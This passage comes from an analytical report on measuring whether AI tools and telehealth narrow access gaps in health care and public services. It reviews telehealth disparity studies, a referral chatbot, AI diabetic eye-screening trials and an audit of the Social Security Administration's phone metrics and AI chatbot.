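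The rule did worst when serious gaps were rare. After calibration, its decisions were 54.5% worse than the best available ones because it waited too long. This is worrying for small target groups. A clinic with 40 deafblind patients may never have enough data to satisfy the rule, and "collect more data" could become a permanent excuse for not acting. Fan and Wang acknowledge the problem and suggest pooling data, recruiting more people from the affected group, or acting as a precaution.

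Precautions make most sense when they are cheap and easy to reverse. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a booking assistant is causing disabled patients to miss 50 visits a year, an expected loss of 15 visits. If keeping the old phone line open costs as much as providing five visits, the clinic should keep it, even though a 30% chance is far from statistical proof.

### Who should choose the outcome

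All these methods assume that the evaluator is measuring something the target group wants. Standard participation scales use the same questions for everyone. On the World Health Organization's Disability Assessment Schedule, for example, people report how much difficulty they have had in the past 30 days with things like getting around and joining in community activities. This lets an evaluator compare disabled people with nondisabled people, or one city with another.

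User-set goals let each person decide what would count as success. In goal attainment scaling, a method that began in mental health care, people set goals before an intervention and later score the results, typically from −2 (much less than expected) to +2 (much more). One blind user of an AI agent might want to finish a weekly spreadsheet without asking a colleague, and another might want to shop online faster.

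Disabled authors have argued that outsiders often choose the wrong goals. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds on the work of the Deafblind activist John Lee Clark, who wrote the essay *Against Access*, and the autistic scholar J. Logan Smilges, who wrote, "if anything, I wanted less access." The paper objects that developers rarely question who decides an AI system's goals and which answers count as correct. For instance, blind people often use objects along the way as landmarks, so an empty route can be harder to follow, but many navigation tools built for them treat the widest open space as the best route. Such a tool could do well in a trial that counted collisions even if its users got lost more often.

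In *Disability and Assistive Technology in Population-Based Data*, Danemayer and Holloway cite a review that found little overlap between technology research for autistic people and autistic people's own priorities. Much of the technology aimed to make their behaviour look more typical. Danemayer and Holloway also criticise disability-adjusted life years, a common measure of disease burden that relies on expert panels to rate how bad each condition is. An AI tool that lets a blind woman travel alone could improve her life a great deal but barely affect this measure, because it doesn't cure her blindness.

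Letting users set their own goals is a good way to measure whether a tool helped them, but a weaker way to measure a gap between groups, because people's goals depend on what they think is possible. Suppose disabled and nondisabled people both reach 80% of their goals. The gap would appear to be zero even if the disabled people hoped to leave the house once a week and the nondisabled people hoped to change careers. A vendor could also raise the success rate by steering users towards easy goals.

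An evaluator can use a shared outcome and personal goals for separate purposes. Members of the target group, including people with different impairments and people who don't use the tool, should choose the shared outcome for measuring the gap, such as getting a needed visit without asking a relative for help. Each participant can also set personal goals before learning whether they will get the AI, so that they don't choose goals to fit what the tool is supposed to do. Comparing goal scores between the people who got the AI and those who didn't then shows whether it helped people reach the goals they chose. The target group should also help decide the smallest change worth detecting, because halving that change quadruples the number of people the trial needs.

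## Which gaps moved with telehealth and AI in health care

Telehealth means visits by phone or video, mostly without AI. Researchers have studied its effect on access gaps far more than the effect of AI tools that do part of the work themselves, such as examining a photograph of an eye or taking a referral.

Telehealth studies are relevant to AI because patients face many of the same obstacles with both. They may need a device, a connection and an interface in their own language, and the clinic has to offer them the service. But AI could add capacity in a way that telehealth can't, because an AI eye exam can stand in for a specialist's appointment, while a video call still needs a clinician. Telehealth studies can't show whether an AI system makes more mistakes with some groups. Most of the large studies cover the pandemic, when clinics cut back in-person visits just as telehealth arrived.

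### Telehealth in Wisconsin

*Telehealth Expansion, Internet Speed, and Primary Care Access Before and During COVID-19* (Tilhou, Jain and DeLeire, 2024) followed 172,387 adults on Medicaid in Wisconsin from June 2019 to December 2021. Telehealth rose from almost nothing to more than half of primary care visits in April 2020, then settled at about 8% by late 2021. Total visits stayed below their pre-pandemic level, so telehealth replaced only part of the care patients had lost.

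The study uses difference-in-differences, comparing how much each group's visits changed. But telehealth and the pandemic reached every group in the same month, so the estimates show which groups took up telehealth most, but they don't show what would have happened without it.

The table compares groups in the first three months of the pandemic. The group that had more visits beforehand comes first in each row.

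| Groups compared | Monthly visits per 100 people before | Increase in telehealth visits | Share of lost in-person visits that telehealth replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and rural | 14.3 and 12.3 | 64% larger for urban | 55% and 42% |
| White and Black | 14.8 and 11.1 | Nearly equal | 49% and 64% |
| Lowest and highest income band | 14.1 and 13.1 | 9% smaller for highest band | 53% and 56% |
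| Areas with high-speed and slower internet | 14.2 and 11.4 | 55% larger for high-speed | 54% and 47% |

Urban patients gained more telehealth visits than rural ones, which Tilhou and colleagues describe as widening the existing gap. What matters more for access is the total number of visits, and the table allows a rough estimate of that. If telehealth added *T* visits and replaced a share *r* of the lost in-person visits, then:

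Fall in total visits = *T*/*r* − *T*

By this formula, total visits fell by about three per 100 people per month in both urban and rural areas, and the gap between them hardly changed. Urban patients used more telehealth, but they also lost more in-person visits.

The racial gap shrank in those months. Telehealth added about three visits per 100 people for both groups, but total visits fell by about three for White patients and by less than two for Black patients. The gap therefore narrowed from 3.7 visits to between 2 and 2.5, mostly because White patients had more in-person visits to begin with and lost more of them. Over the whole period to December 2021, telehealth visits rose 10% less for Black patients than for White patients. The study doesn't report what share of lost visits telehealth replaced over that longer period, so the change in the total gap can't be calculated.

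The poorest patients already had more visits, and they also took up telehealth more. Over the whole period, the increase was 19% smaller in the highest income band than in the lowest. But even the highest band consists of Medicaid patients with incomes just above the poverty line, so the study can't show how the gap between poor and rich patients changed.

Areas with faster internet had more telehealth, but differences between groups remained. Among people in high-speed areas, the early increase in telehealth visits was 57% larger for urban than for rural patients. Tilhou and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that extending high-speed internet is unlikely to close the gaps. They counted an area as high-speed if providers offered at least 940 megabits per second in its typical block, and a video call needs only a small fraction of that. Many people in the slower areas may have had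 adequate connections, and some in the fast areas may have been unable to afford one. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a household with no internet got a working connection.

*The Association of Broadband Internet Access and Telemedicine Utilization*, a study of rural Tennessee, found that people in areas with more broadband used more telemedicine but were no more or less likely to go without any care. This suggests that better broadband may change how people get care more than whether they get it. The Wisconsin figures are consistent with this, since total visits fell by roughly three per 100 people in areas with faster connections and in areas with slower ones.

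Weak digital skills can't be the whole explanation either. In a Wisconsin study, telehealth visits increased about a third less among people aged 18 to 25 than among those aged 26 to 35. The study left out disabled adults and anyone whose Medicaid coverage had lapsed, two groups for whom remote visits might matter a great deal.

### Why telehealth studies disagree

*The role of increasing synchronous telehealth use during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) reviewed 48 studies, all with a control group. Telehealth use grew most among White, younger, English-speaking and urban patients, and the review concluded that telehealth had not reduced existing disparities in access.

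Individual studies vary widely. *Demographic and Socioeconomic Disparities in Telemedicine Use* pooled five studies of people with type 2 diabetes and found that Black patients had 45% lower odds of using telemedicine than White patients. In one of the five, Black patients' odds were 52% higher, though that could be due to chance. Almost all the variation between the studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average may not describe any of them well.

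Geography explains some of the disagreement. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Telemedicine Use* (Marcondes, Normand and colleagues, 2024) covers 14.3 million people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. The table shows how many more or fewer telemedicine visits Black and Hispanic patients had than White patients between March 2021 and February 2022. The average was 93.3 visits per 100 people.

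| Adjustment | Black patients, per 100 people | Hispanic patients, per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | +16.7 | +32.9 |
| Age, sex and illnesses | −2.4 | +23.8 |
| Age, sex, illnesses and region | −7.9 | −13.2 |

Black and Hispanic patients used more telemedicine nationally because they were more likely to live in regions where everyone used it heavily. Within a region, they used less than similar White patients. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose White patients have 150 visits per 100 people in one region and 50 in another, while Black patients have 140 and 45. If 70% of Black patients and 30% of White patients live in the first region, the national averages are 111.5 for Black patients and 80 for White patients. A study of a single hospital system and a national survey would find opposite gaps, and both would be correct.

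Whether to adjust for region depends on the question. A government checking whether Black patients received as much telemedicine as White patients should look at the unadjusted figures, while a hospital checking whether it serves its own patients equally should compare people within its area. Marcondes and colleagues point out that where people live may reflect segregation as well as preference, so adjusting for region can remove part of an unfair difference from the results.

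Neither comparison shows whether access improved. After adjustment for health and region, Black patients had 132 fewer total visits per 100 people than White patients in 2019 and 166 fewer in the second pandemic year. For Hispanic patients, the gap grew from 107 to 186. Telemedicine accounted for only about 5% of the later gap for Black patients and 7% for Hispanic patients, so most of the gap would have remained even if everyone within a region had used telemedicine equally.

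The telemedicine gap was concentrated in mental health care. After the same adjustments, Black patients had 11.7 fewer mental health visits by telemedicine per 100 people than White patients. That is larger than their overall telemedicine gap of 7.9, so they must have had slightly more telemedicine visits than White patients for all other care. For Hispanic patients, mental health visits accounted for 12.1 of the overall gap of 13.2.

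### Phone-first and video-first clinics

How a health system delivers telehealth may also affect who uses it. Shih, Kuznia and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in Telemedicine Use for Patients With Diabetes*, compared two systems in San Francisco from July 2020 to March 2021. The academic system encouraged video, while the safety-net system, which mainly treats people on low incomes, delivered more than 95% of its telemedicine visits by phone. The table shows the share of patients in each group who had at least one remote visit.

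| Patients with diabetes | Academic system, mostly video | Safety-net system, mostly phone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 86% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 90% | 89% |
| Aged 75 and over | 72% | 88% |
| White | 78% | 86% |
| Asian | 68% | 89% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 74% | 84% |
| Prefer English | 74% | 84% |
| Prefer Chinese | 68% | 93% |

In the video-first system, the oldest patients were 18 points behind the youngest, and Asian patients were 10 points behind White patients. In the phone-first system, the age gap was one point and Asian patients were slightly ahead. After Shih and colleagues adjusted for health and other characteristics, the academic system still had an age gap and lower use among Asian and Latino patients.

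This comparison covers only two systems, so the difference between them can't be attributed entirely to the phone. The safety-net system may simply have had more experience with patients who have limited digital access. But other evidence also suggests that the phone helps. In the Medicare data, Black patients had 9.8 fewer video visits per 100 people than similar White patients in the same region, but 1.6 more phone visits. *Association of Adequacy of Broadband Internet Service With Access to Primary Care* found that American veterans in areas with inadequate broadband relied more on the phone and had far fewer video visits. An AI booking assistant that also answers an ordinary phone line would probably leave out fewer people than one available only as an app.

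The San Francisco comparison has two other limits. It included only patients who had some kind of visit during those nine months, so it leaves out people who stopped getting care. Also, patients seen only in person weren't necessarily worse off. Tilhou and colleagues warn that nobody is sure how effective phone-only visits are, so equal use of telehealth could hide unequal care if one group mostly gets phone calls.

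Payment rules affect the choice between phone and video visits. Marcondes and colleagues report that several American states require insurers to pay for phone visits for the sake of equity. Shih and colleagues argue that health systems have little reason to offer phone visits if they earn less from them than from video visits.

### A chatbot for therapy referrals

One of the best-known claims that AI can narrow an access gap also comes from mental health care. NHS Talking Therapies offers free psychological treatment for anxiety and depression in England, and people can refer themselves. Some local services use a chatbot, made by the company Limbic, that asks about a person's symptoms and passes the referral to staff.

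Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot*, studied 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 6% at services without the chatbot and by 15% at services with it, where they rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities and by 179% among nonbinary people. Users' comments suggested that some liked not having to talk to a human. Researchers at Limbic, which makes the chatbot, led the study, so the company had a stake in the result.

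The comparison with other services is a strength, and the result is encouraging. However, the chatbot was not randomly assigned, and services that chose it may also have been making other efforts to reach more people. The 179% increase also started from a very small number of patients.

Even with a larger percentage rise in referrals, people from ethnic minorities could have fallen further behind in absolute terms if their referral rate started much lower. To judge whether that gap is unfair, an evaluator would also need to know how many people in each group had anxiety or depression.

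A referral is an early step in getting care. If a service gets 15% more referrals but no additional therapists, some patients will wait longer. A better test would follow everyone who contacted the service and compare how many in each group started treatment, finished it and recovered.

### AI eye exams in the clinic

The evidence on AI eye exams is more detailed. Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment often prevents blindness, but many patients miss their yearly exam because it requires a separate appointment elsewhere. Johns Hopkins uses an AI system, LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), that gives a diagnosis from retinal photographs within about a minute.

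*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 in Baltimore. All 81 people in the AI group had an eye exam. Staff referred the control group to an eye specialist, and 18 of those 82 people (22%) had an exam.

The AI group's 100% completion rate is less surprising given that these patients had just agreed to take part and had the exam during the same visit, while the control group had six months to make a separate trip. The trial is strong evidence that an exam on the spot gets more patients examined than a referral does. It doesn't show that AI was essential, since staff could have taken the same photographs and sent them to a human reader, though the results would usually have come later.

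The trial also can't show that AI narrowed a racial gap in which Black patients were behind, because they weren't behind in the control group. Before the trial, 63% of the 35 participants who had never had an eye exam were Black, compared with 28% of those who had. Everyone in the AI group then had an exam, so no gap remained there. In the control group, about 31% of Black patients (10 of 32) and 14% of White patients (6 of 42) had the exam, though the numbers are small enough that this difference could be chance.

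In their comparison of Johns Hopkins clinics, discussed earlier, Huang and colleagues also reported results by neighbourhood. At the clinics with AI, the share of patients from the most deprived areas who had a yearly exam rose from 45.3% in 2019 to 54.9% in 2021, while the share from the least deprived areas stayed at 53.7%. At the other clinics, the most deprived patients' rate fell from 41.5% to 38.4%, and the least deprived patients' rate hardly changed. Relative to the least deprived patients, the most deprived therefore gained about 13 percentage points more at the AI clinics than at the others (a triple difference based on the reported changes, with a rough range of 6 to 21). This is among the best evidence that an AI tool narrowed an access gap, although only about 420 patients at the AI clinics came from the least deprived areas.

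Huang and colleagues also report that the largest gap in each category in 2019 had shrunk by 2021. This is much weaker evidence, because the largest of many gaps is usually partly due to chance and tends to shrink when measured again. The largest racial gap was between 25 American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 15 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients.

Some groups hardly gained at the AI clinics. The rate rose by 0.4 percentage points for Asian patients and 2.8 for patients with military insurance, but both groups had started above 60%. Patients who didn't speak English also gained little, although their rate had plenty of room to rise. The study didn't investigate why.

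Both studies come from Johns Hopkins, use data from 2019 to 2022 and share several authors. The National Eye Institute and the Diabetes Research Connection funded the trial. According to The Hospitalist, one shared author, Michael Abramoff, has been an investor, director and consultant for Digital Diagnostics, which makes the AI system. His ties to the company and the overlap between the studies are good reasons to treat the results as early and look for confirmation elsewhere, though they don't cast doubt on a count of 81 exams out of 81.

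### Later studies of AI eye exams

Two later reviews pooled studies of AI eye screening. One of them, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025), combined data on 20,108 patients and found that AI multiplied the odds of attending by 1.89. That figure mixes two steps, because some studies counted screening exams and others counted specialist visits after a bad result.

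It also depends heavily on the Johns Hopkins clinics, which supplied about 87% of the patients. In 2021, 54.5% of patients at the Johns Hopkins clinics with AI had an exam, compared with 40.3% at those without it. But in 2019, before the first group had any AI, the rates were already 46.1% and 40.4%. The review counted that existing difference as part of the AI's effect.

Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, looked only at whether patients attended after a referral. Across six studies, AI-assisted screening raised attendance by 24 percentage points (confidence interval 13 to 35). They rate this evidence as low-certainty, partly because the results varied so much. Some clinics also added reminders or phone calls when they introduced the AI, so the AI may not account for the whole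 increase.

The largest effect came from the Baltimore trial, but it compares patients who had an abnormal result with patients who had only a routine referral. In the AI group, 16 of the 25 patients with an abnormal result (64%) saw a specialist within six months, compared with 18 of the 83 patients in the control group (22%). Someone who has just heard that their eyes may be damaged has a much stronger reason to go. As a share of everyone in each group, 20% of the AI group saw a specialist after an abnormal result, compared with 22% of the control group after a routine referral.

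The AI still did well, because the patients it referred to specialists were more likely to need care. None of the 18 specialist visits in the control group found diabetic eye disease. In the AI group, a retina specialist reviewed the photographs, and the reported accuracy figures imply that about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease.

A trial in Rwanda gives a clearer estimate of how much immediate results help. The researchers used AI to screen everyone, then randomly assigned the 275 patients who needed a referral to get their result either immediately or three to five days later. Leigh and colleagues report that 51.5% of the first group attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of the second. Immediate results therefore helped, but nearly half the patients who got them still didn't attend.

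According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, older patients, men and people in rural areas were more likely to attend in the Rwandan trial. A programme that counted only screenings would miss the lower attendance among women.

More evidence is coming from places that serve poorer patients. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*, a trial protocol published in October 2025, describes a test of AI screening in American community health centres. Fewer than a third of these centres offer eye care on site. The protocol's authors include staff of Eyenuk, which makes an AI eye-screening system, so this trial also has commercial ties.

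### What regulators and quality measures count

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in 2018 for adults aged 22 and over, based on a trial of how accurately it detected disease. The system had 87% sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it caught) and 91% specificity (the share of healthy eyes it cleared), with no sign of racial bias. An AI that missed more disease in Black patients could do harm however many of them it screened. However, equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal access. The Baltimore trial used the system outside its approved age range, with a specialist reviewing every photograph as a safeguard.

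American health plans and clinics also report standard quality measures, including the share of diabetic patients who have a yearly eye exam. AI exams count towards that measure. Huang and colleagues note that wider use of the technology could raise clinics' scores and what insurers pay them, which gives clinics a reason to screen the patients they have been missing. But the measure only records whether an exam happened, so a clinic could score very well even if many patients with abnormal results never got treatment.

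### From screening to treatment

Screening prevents blindness only if the people who need treatment get it. In the Baltimore trial, nine of the 25 flagged patients didn't see a specialist within six months. The share of patients with the disease who were seen could be anywhere from one in ten, if all nine had it, to all of them, if all nine were false alarms. The nine were more likely than the others to be Black and on Medicaid, though with so few patients this could be chance. The trial's results don't include who received treatment.

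Unequal follow-up could cancel a gain in screening. At the Johns Hopkins clinics with AI, 57.4% of Black patients and 51.0% of White patients had an exam in 2021. In a hypothetical case, equal shares of each group need treatment, and 50% of Black patients and 60% of White patients receive it after an abnormal result. Then 29% of the Black patients who need treatment would get it, compared with 31% of the White patients.

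*Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa* (Zulu, Ngassa Piotie and colleagues, 2025) describes 120 people with diabetes who had their eyes screened at a public health centre in the Tshwane district in 2022. An optometrist and an AI system both examined photographs of their eyes. The AI identified diabetic retinopathy in 28 people and the optometrist in 19, but the optometrist decided whom to refer.

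| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Screened | 120 |
| Referred to an eye doctor | 79 |
| Outcome of referral known | 25 |
| Known to have received treatment | 11 |

Of the 11 people, six had cataract surgery, two were treated for severe glaucoma, and three had injections or laser treatment for diabetic retinopathy. Another patient with cataracts declined surgery for fear of going blind. Most of the others with known outcomes were due for follow-up, which may have been all they needed.

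Nobody knows what happened to the other 54 people the optometrist referred, so the share of referred people who received treatment could be anywhere from 14% to 82%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the programme narrowed a gap. But primary care in the area had no screening for diabetic eye disease before the programme began, and at least three people with the disease received treatment that may have saved their sight.

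Even at this scale, the clinic could book only a limited number of patients each week, and the optometrist worried about the extra work. Zulu and colleagues suggest that AI could ease that burden. It could speed up the reading of photographs, but two-thirds of the people screened needed a referral, so faster screening would also send more patients to the same hospital eye department.

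## Digital government statistics and what claimants received

Government agencies mostly report operational metrics for their digital services, such as the average wait and the number of calls handled. These figures don't show whether people who claim a benefit get the right decision and the money. The phone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, is a well-documented case because an independent auditor recalculated the agency's figures and listed what they leave out.

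Callers to the Social Security Administration's (SSA) national 800 number can use automated services or ask for an employee. Since August 2024, the line has run on a new platform that includes an AI chatbot, which answers 74 frequently asked questions. In July 2025, the agency removed most phone statistics from its website, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked its inspector general to audit them. The SSA Office of the Inspector General responded with *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

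### How average speed of answer works

SSA's main phone statistic is average speed of answer, which it defines as the average time callers actively wait on hold before they speak to an employee. If the estimated wait is over five minutes, the system offers a callback. SSA counts anyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes. Someone who holds for 20 minutes and then accepts a later offer counts as having waited 20 minutes, however long the callback takes.

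Let *h* be the average time on hold among callers who hold until an employee answers, and *b* the share of answered callers who take a callback at the first offer. Leaving aside the people who accept a later offer:

Average speed of answer = (1 − *b*) × *h*

The average can therefore fall without anyone reaching an employee sooner. Suppose everyone has to wait an hour, either on hold or for a callback. The average speed of answer is 30 minutes if half the callers choose a callback, and 12 minutes if 80% do.

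In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), SSA employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who waited on hold and spoke to another 23.8 million callers by calling them back. Callbacks made up about 72% of these conversations. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* compares the published average wait with callers' actual waits.

| Fiscal 2025 | Average |
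|---|---|
| Published average speed of answer | 15.9 minutes |
| Time on hold, for callers who held | 59 minutes |
| Wait for a callback | 1 hour 51 minutes |

The formula gives 16.6 minutes for these callers (0.281 × 59), close to the published figure. Counting both routes, callers waited about 96 minutes on average to speak to an employee, six times the published figure. (Sources differ slightly on the annual averages. The audit and the Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* both give an average speed of answer of 15 minutes, and the audit gives 108.6 minutes for callbacks. Nextgov's 15.9 is close to what one gets by giving all 12 months equal weight.)

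Waiting for a callback is usually easier than holding on the line, since people can do something else in the meantime. A retired person at home may hardly mind the wait, but it is harder for someone who has borrowed a phone for the afternoon. The system stops calling after three unanswered attempts, and SSA cancels any callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day, so anyone not reached has to start again.

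The published average made waits look much shorter than they were, but it correctly showed that they had improved. All the measures in this table were better in September 2025 than in January or the previous October.

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Time on hold, for callers who held | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
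| Wait for a callback | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

### Twenty-five million calls

These wait times cover only callers who eventually spoke to someone. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reported that in fiscal 2025 "about 25 million calls ended without the callers receiving service". Callers hung up, missed their callback, never got one, or found every line busy. The figure is for calls rather than people, so one person who called repeatedly could account for several.

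| What happened to the call | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 35 million | 37% |
| An employee handled it | 33 million | 35% |
| The caller or the system abandoned it | 23 million | 25% |
| The caller got a busy message | 3 million | 3% |

About 57 million calls reached the queue for an employee or a busy message, and 58% of them ended in a conversation. Streetsblog California had the idea of treating the wait for a car that never comes as infinite. If failed calls are counted in the same way, the median wait was longer than about 87% of the waits that ended in an answer. This method is harsh because some people who hung up will have got through later. SSA told the auditors that it had no information on median waits.

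An agency can also shorten its average wait by turning callers away. In March 2025, 29.4% of callers who wanted an employee got a busy message, the highest rate of the year, yet the average speed of answer improved from 26.1 minutes to 19.7. Callers get a busy message when the queues are full, and on the new platform SSA sets how many calls each queue can hold. A lower limit would shorten the wait for callers who get through to a queue. The audit describes a surge of calls that SSA attributed to a new law affecting 3.2 million beneficiaries, but it doesn't show that SSA lowered the limits in March.

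### What counts as an automated call

The audit reports that automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025. The figures behind this apparent tenfold increase have two problems.

Until April 2025, the Social Security Administration (SSA) counted automated responses instead of calls, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and then about office locations counted twice. The auditors vouch for the automated-call figures only from May 2025. The earlier baseline is also doubtful. A table SSA prepared for Congress in 2026 shows 6.7 million self-service calls in the first seven months of fiscal 2024, or nearly a million a month.

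Combining that table with the audit gives monthly averages of 3.5 million self-service calls from October 2024 to April 2025, 2.0 million for the rest of the fiscal year, and 1.9 million from October 2025 to April 2026. The end of the surge in calls probably explains some of the drop in spring 2025, but the correction to the counting must explain some of it too. If the table's figure for 2024 is right, automated calls have roughly doubled since then.

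The same problem affects SSA's claim to have served 65% more callers in fiscal 2025. Over the first seven months, the total rose by 19.1 million from the same months a year earlier. Self-service accounted for 17.9 million of that increase, and nearly all those months came before the correction. Employees served only 7% more people.

"Automation" also includes ordinary phone menus that let people order a Medicare card or check a claim's status. The audit doesn't report how many calls the AI chatbot answered.

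No one knows how many automated calls solved the caller's problem. In SSA's post-call survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but SSA offers the survey only to people who spoke to an employee. It collects opinions of the automated service through its website, which people who rely on the phone are the least likely to use. SSA would probably count a claimant as served if she asked why her payment hadn't arrived, heard a general answer about payment dates and hung up.

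### The agency's reply and its 2026 results

The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* emphasises the auditors' conclusion that the published phone metrics were accurate and service had improved. Commissioner Frank Bisignano said, "We are serving more Americans at significantly faster speeds than ever before." Warren accused him of lying about wait times.

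The auditors confirmed that SSA employees calculated average speed of answer according to the agency's own definition and that waits fell. But the press release calls the result "the average wait time", which it isn't. The auditors also didn't check any data from before fiscal 2025, so they can't confirm the claim "than ever before". According to Nextgov, Bisignano had told lawmakers that the agency changed its published metrics to avoid discouraging people from calling.

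The fiscal 2026 figures are better still. Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes, down from 28 in fiscal 2024. It also reports that automation handled 40% of calls and that there were no busy messages in the last six months of the year. An agency release reprinted by the Cibola Citizen reports an average of 0.6 minutes for July 2026, "a 98 percent reduction" from 34 minutes in fiscal 2024. The 34-minute average covers only the first seven months of fiscal 2024, when waits were longer than in the year as a whole.

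Even so, the callback problem should shrink as waits get shorter. If SSA still offers callbacks only when the estimated wait exceeds five minutes, few callers can have been offered one in a month when the true wait was under a minute. An average of 0.6 minutes made up mostly of callbacks is possible in principle, and SSA could settle whether that happened by publishing the hold and callback times again.

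### AI, callbacks or more staff

Several things changed at once, and the audit credits both the new platform and the reassignment of staff without estimating how much each contributed. Judging by the monthly figures, the reassignment seems to have mattered a lot. In July 2025, SSA began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the 800 number, which increased available staff from about 4,050 to 5,030. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 minutes in July.

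The table for Congress allows a longer comparison. Social Security Administration (2026) describes it as part of a "360-degree view" of the agency's performance.

| October to April | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the 800 number | 48.2 million | 58.8 million | 48.3 million |
| Served by employees | 16.3 million | 17.5 million | 22.9 million |
| Served by automation | 6.7 million | 24.7 million (partly overcounted) | 13.2 million |
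| Share of calls answered, by SSA's measure | 54.7% | 48.4% | 75% |
| Average speed of answer | 34.0 minutes | 20.3 minutes | 8.4 minutes |

Between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, the average speed of answer, a measure of waiting time, fell by more than half. Over the same period, employees served more people, automation reportedly served fewer, and the line received 10.5 million fewer calls. More staff time and fewer calls could therefore explain much of the improvement without any contribution from AI.

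Automation looks more important when fiscal 2026 is compared with the same months of fiscal 2024, when the line received almost exactly as many calls. Employees served 6.6 million more callers in fiscal 2026, and automation served 6.4 million more. Automation shortened the queue considerably if those 6.4 million people would otherwise have waited for an employee, but it may have lengthened the queue if many of them gave up on the machine and called back.

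Much of the extra human help on the 800 number came from elsewhere in the agency. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, the number of callers served by employees rose by 40% on the 800 number but fell by 20% on field-office lines, for a combined increase of 12%. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administrative issues at the Social Security Administration* (2026) reports that the agency has 3,800 fewer customer service staff than in January 2025 and warns that a drop in quality would be harder to see than a drop in speed.

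The audit has no separate hold times for fiscal 2024, so the effect of callbacks on the trend is unknown. If few callers got callbacks that year, the average of about 28 minutes was close to the time callers spent on hold. People who held in fiscal 2025 waited 59 minutes, so in that case their wait would have roughly doubled while the published average nearly halved.

SSA could measure the chatbot's effect by randomly sending half of callers to it and the other half to the old menu. It could then compare how many people in each group had their problem solved and how many called again within two weeks.

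### Disabled callers

None of the phone metrics in the audit separates disabled callers from others, so nobody can use them to calculate an access gap. This is a large omission for an agency that pays disability benefits to 16 million people.

Average speed of answer would also miss a barrier that particularly affects some disabled people. SSA measures the wait from when a caller has asked for an employee and joined the queue. A man with a speech disability who spends ten minutes repeating himself to an AI system and then holds for two minutes has waited two minutes by this measure. If he hangs up on the AI, he isn't included in the average. From May to September 2025, 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system without giving a response or completing a task, and the audit doesn't report how many of them had a disability that made the system hard to use.

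The best evidence on this comes from interviews that Savin, Freitag and Borus conducted for *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* with 52 lawyers, paralegals and benefits specialists at 32 organisations between July and September 2025. Some said that the AI system at the start of each call was especially hard for people with speech or hearing disabilities to use. One client came to a specialist's office for help because the system couldn't understand his speech.

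The interviewees soon learned which word to repeat until the system connected them to a person. Someone who phones once a year about her own claim is less likely to know this. Several interviewees also said that reaching an employee had become easier but less useful, because the system often sent calls to a field office that couldn't open the client's file. "They just can't help you," one said. SSA has since tried to fix this, though the researchers heard informally that problems remained.

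The interviews don't show how common these barriers are. Savin and colleagues recruited most interviewees through mailing lists for benefits advocates, who see the cases that go wrong. But every client in the study had a professional helping them, so people without one may well have had more trouble. Some interviewees described an AI system that SSA had installed only weeks earlier, and it may have improved since. Interviewees also liked some of the changes, including callbacks and estimated wait times.

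### From answered calls to paid claims

An outcome evaluation would follow people from needing a benefit to receiving it. It would report four things, separately for the target group and the comparison group:

- the share of eligible people who applied
- the share of applicants who got a correct decision
- the share of eligible people who were receiving the right amount
- the time from a person's first attempt to apply to their first payment

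*Social Security unraveling* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026) cites an analysis by the Urban Institute, a think tank, which found that the Social Security Administration received 7% fewer disability claims in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. People may have given up on the phone line, or fewer may have needed the benefit, and application counts can't distinguish between the two.

Midwest Disability's *Social Security is Denying More Claims* (2025), a post by a law firm that represents claimants, reports further figures from the Urban Institute. SSA processed 159,000 more claims than in the previous year, and the approval rate fell from 38.7% to 36%. It approved about 812,000 claims, and the published percentages imply almost the same number the year before, so nearly all the extra decisions were denials. Some of these denials may have been correct, for example if the backlog contained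 weaker claims. But a shrinking backlog doesn't mean that more people are getting benefits.

Average processing time has a similar weakness, because a quick but wrong denial lowers the average even though the person then has to appeal. Initial disability decisions took 195 days on average from October 2025 to April 2026, down from 230 two years earlier, which is a real gain for people who get the right decision. Hearings took another 266 days on average, so a claimant who wins at a hearing might wait at least 461 days, not counting the review that normally comes in between. One lawyer told Savin and colleagues that an examiner cancelled a client's medical exam and SSA denied the claim without rescheduling the exam.

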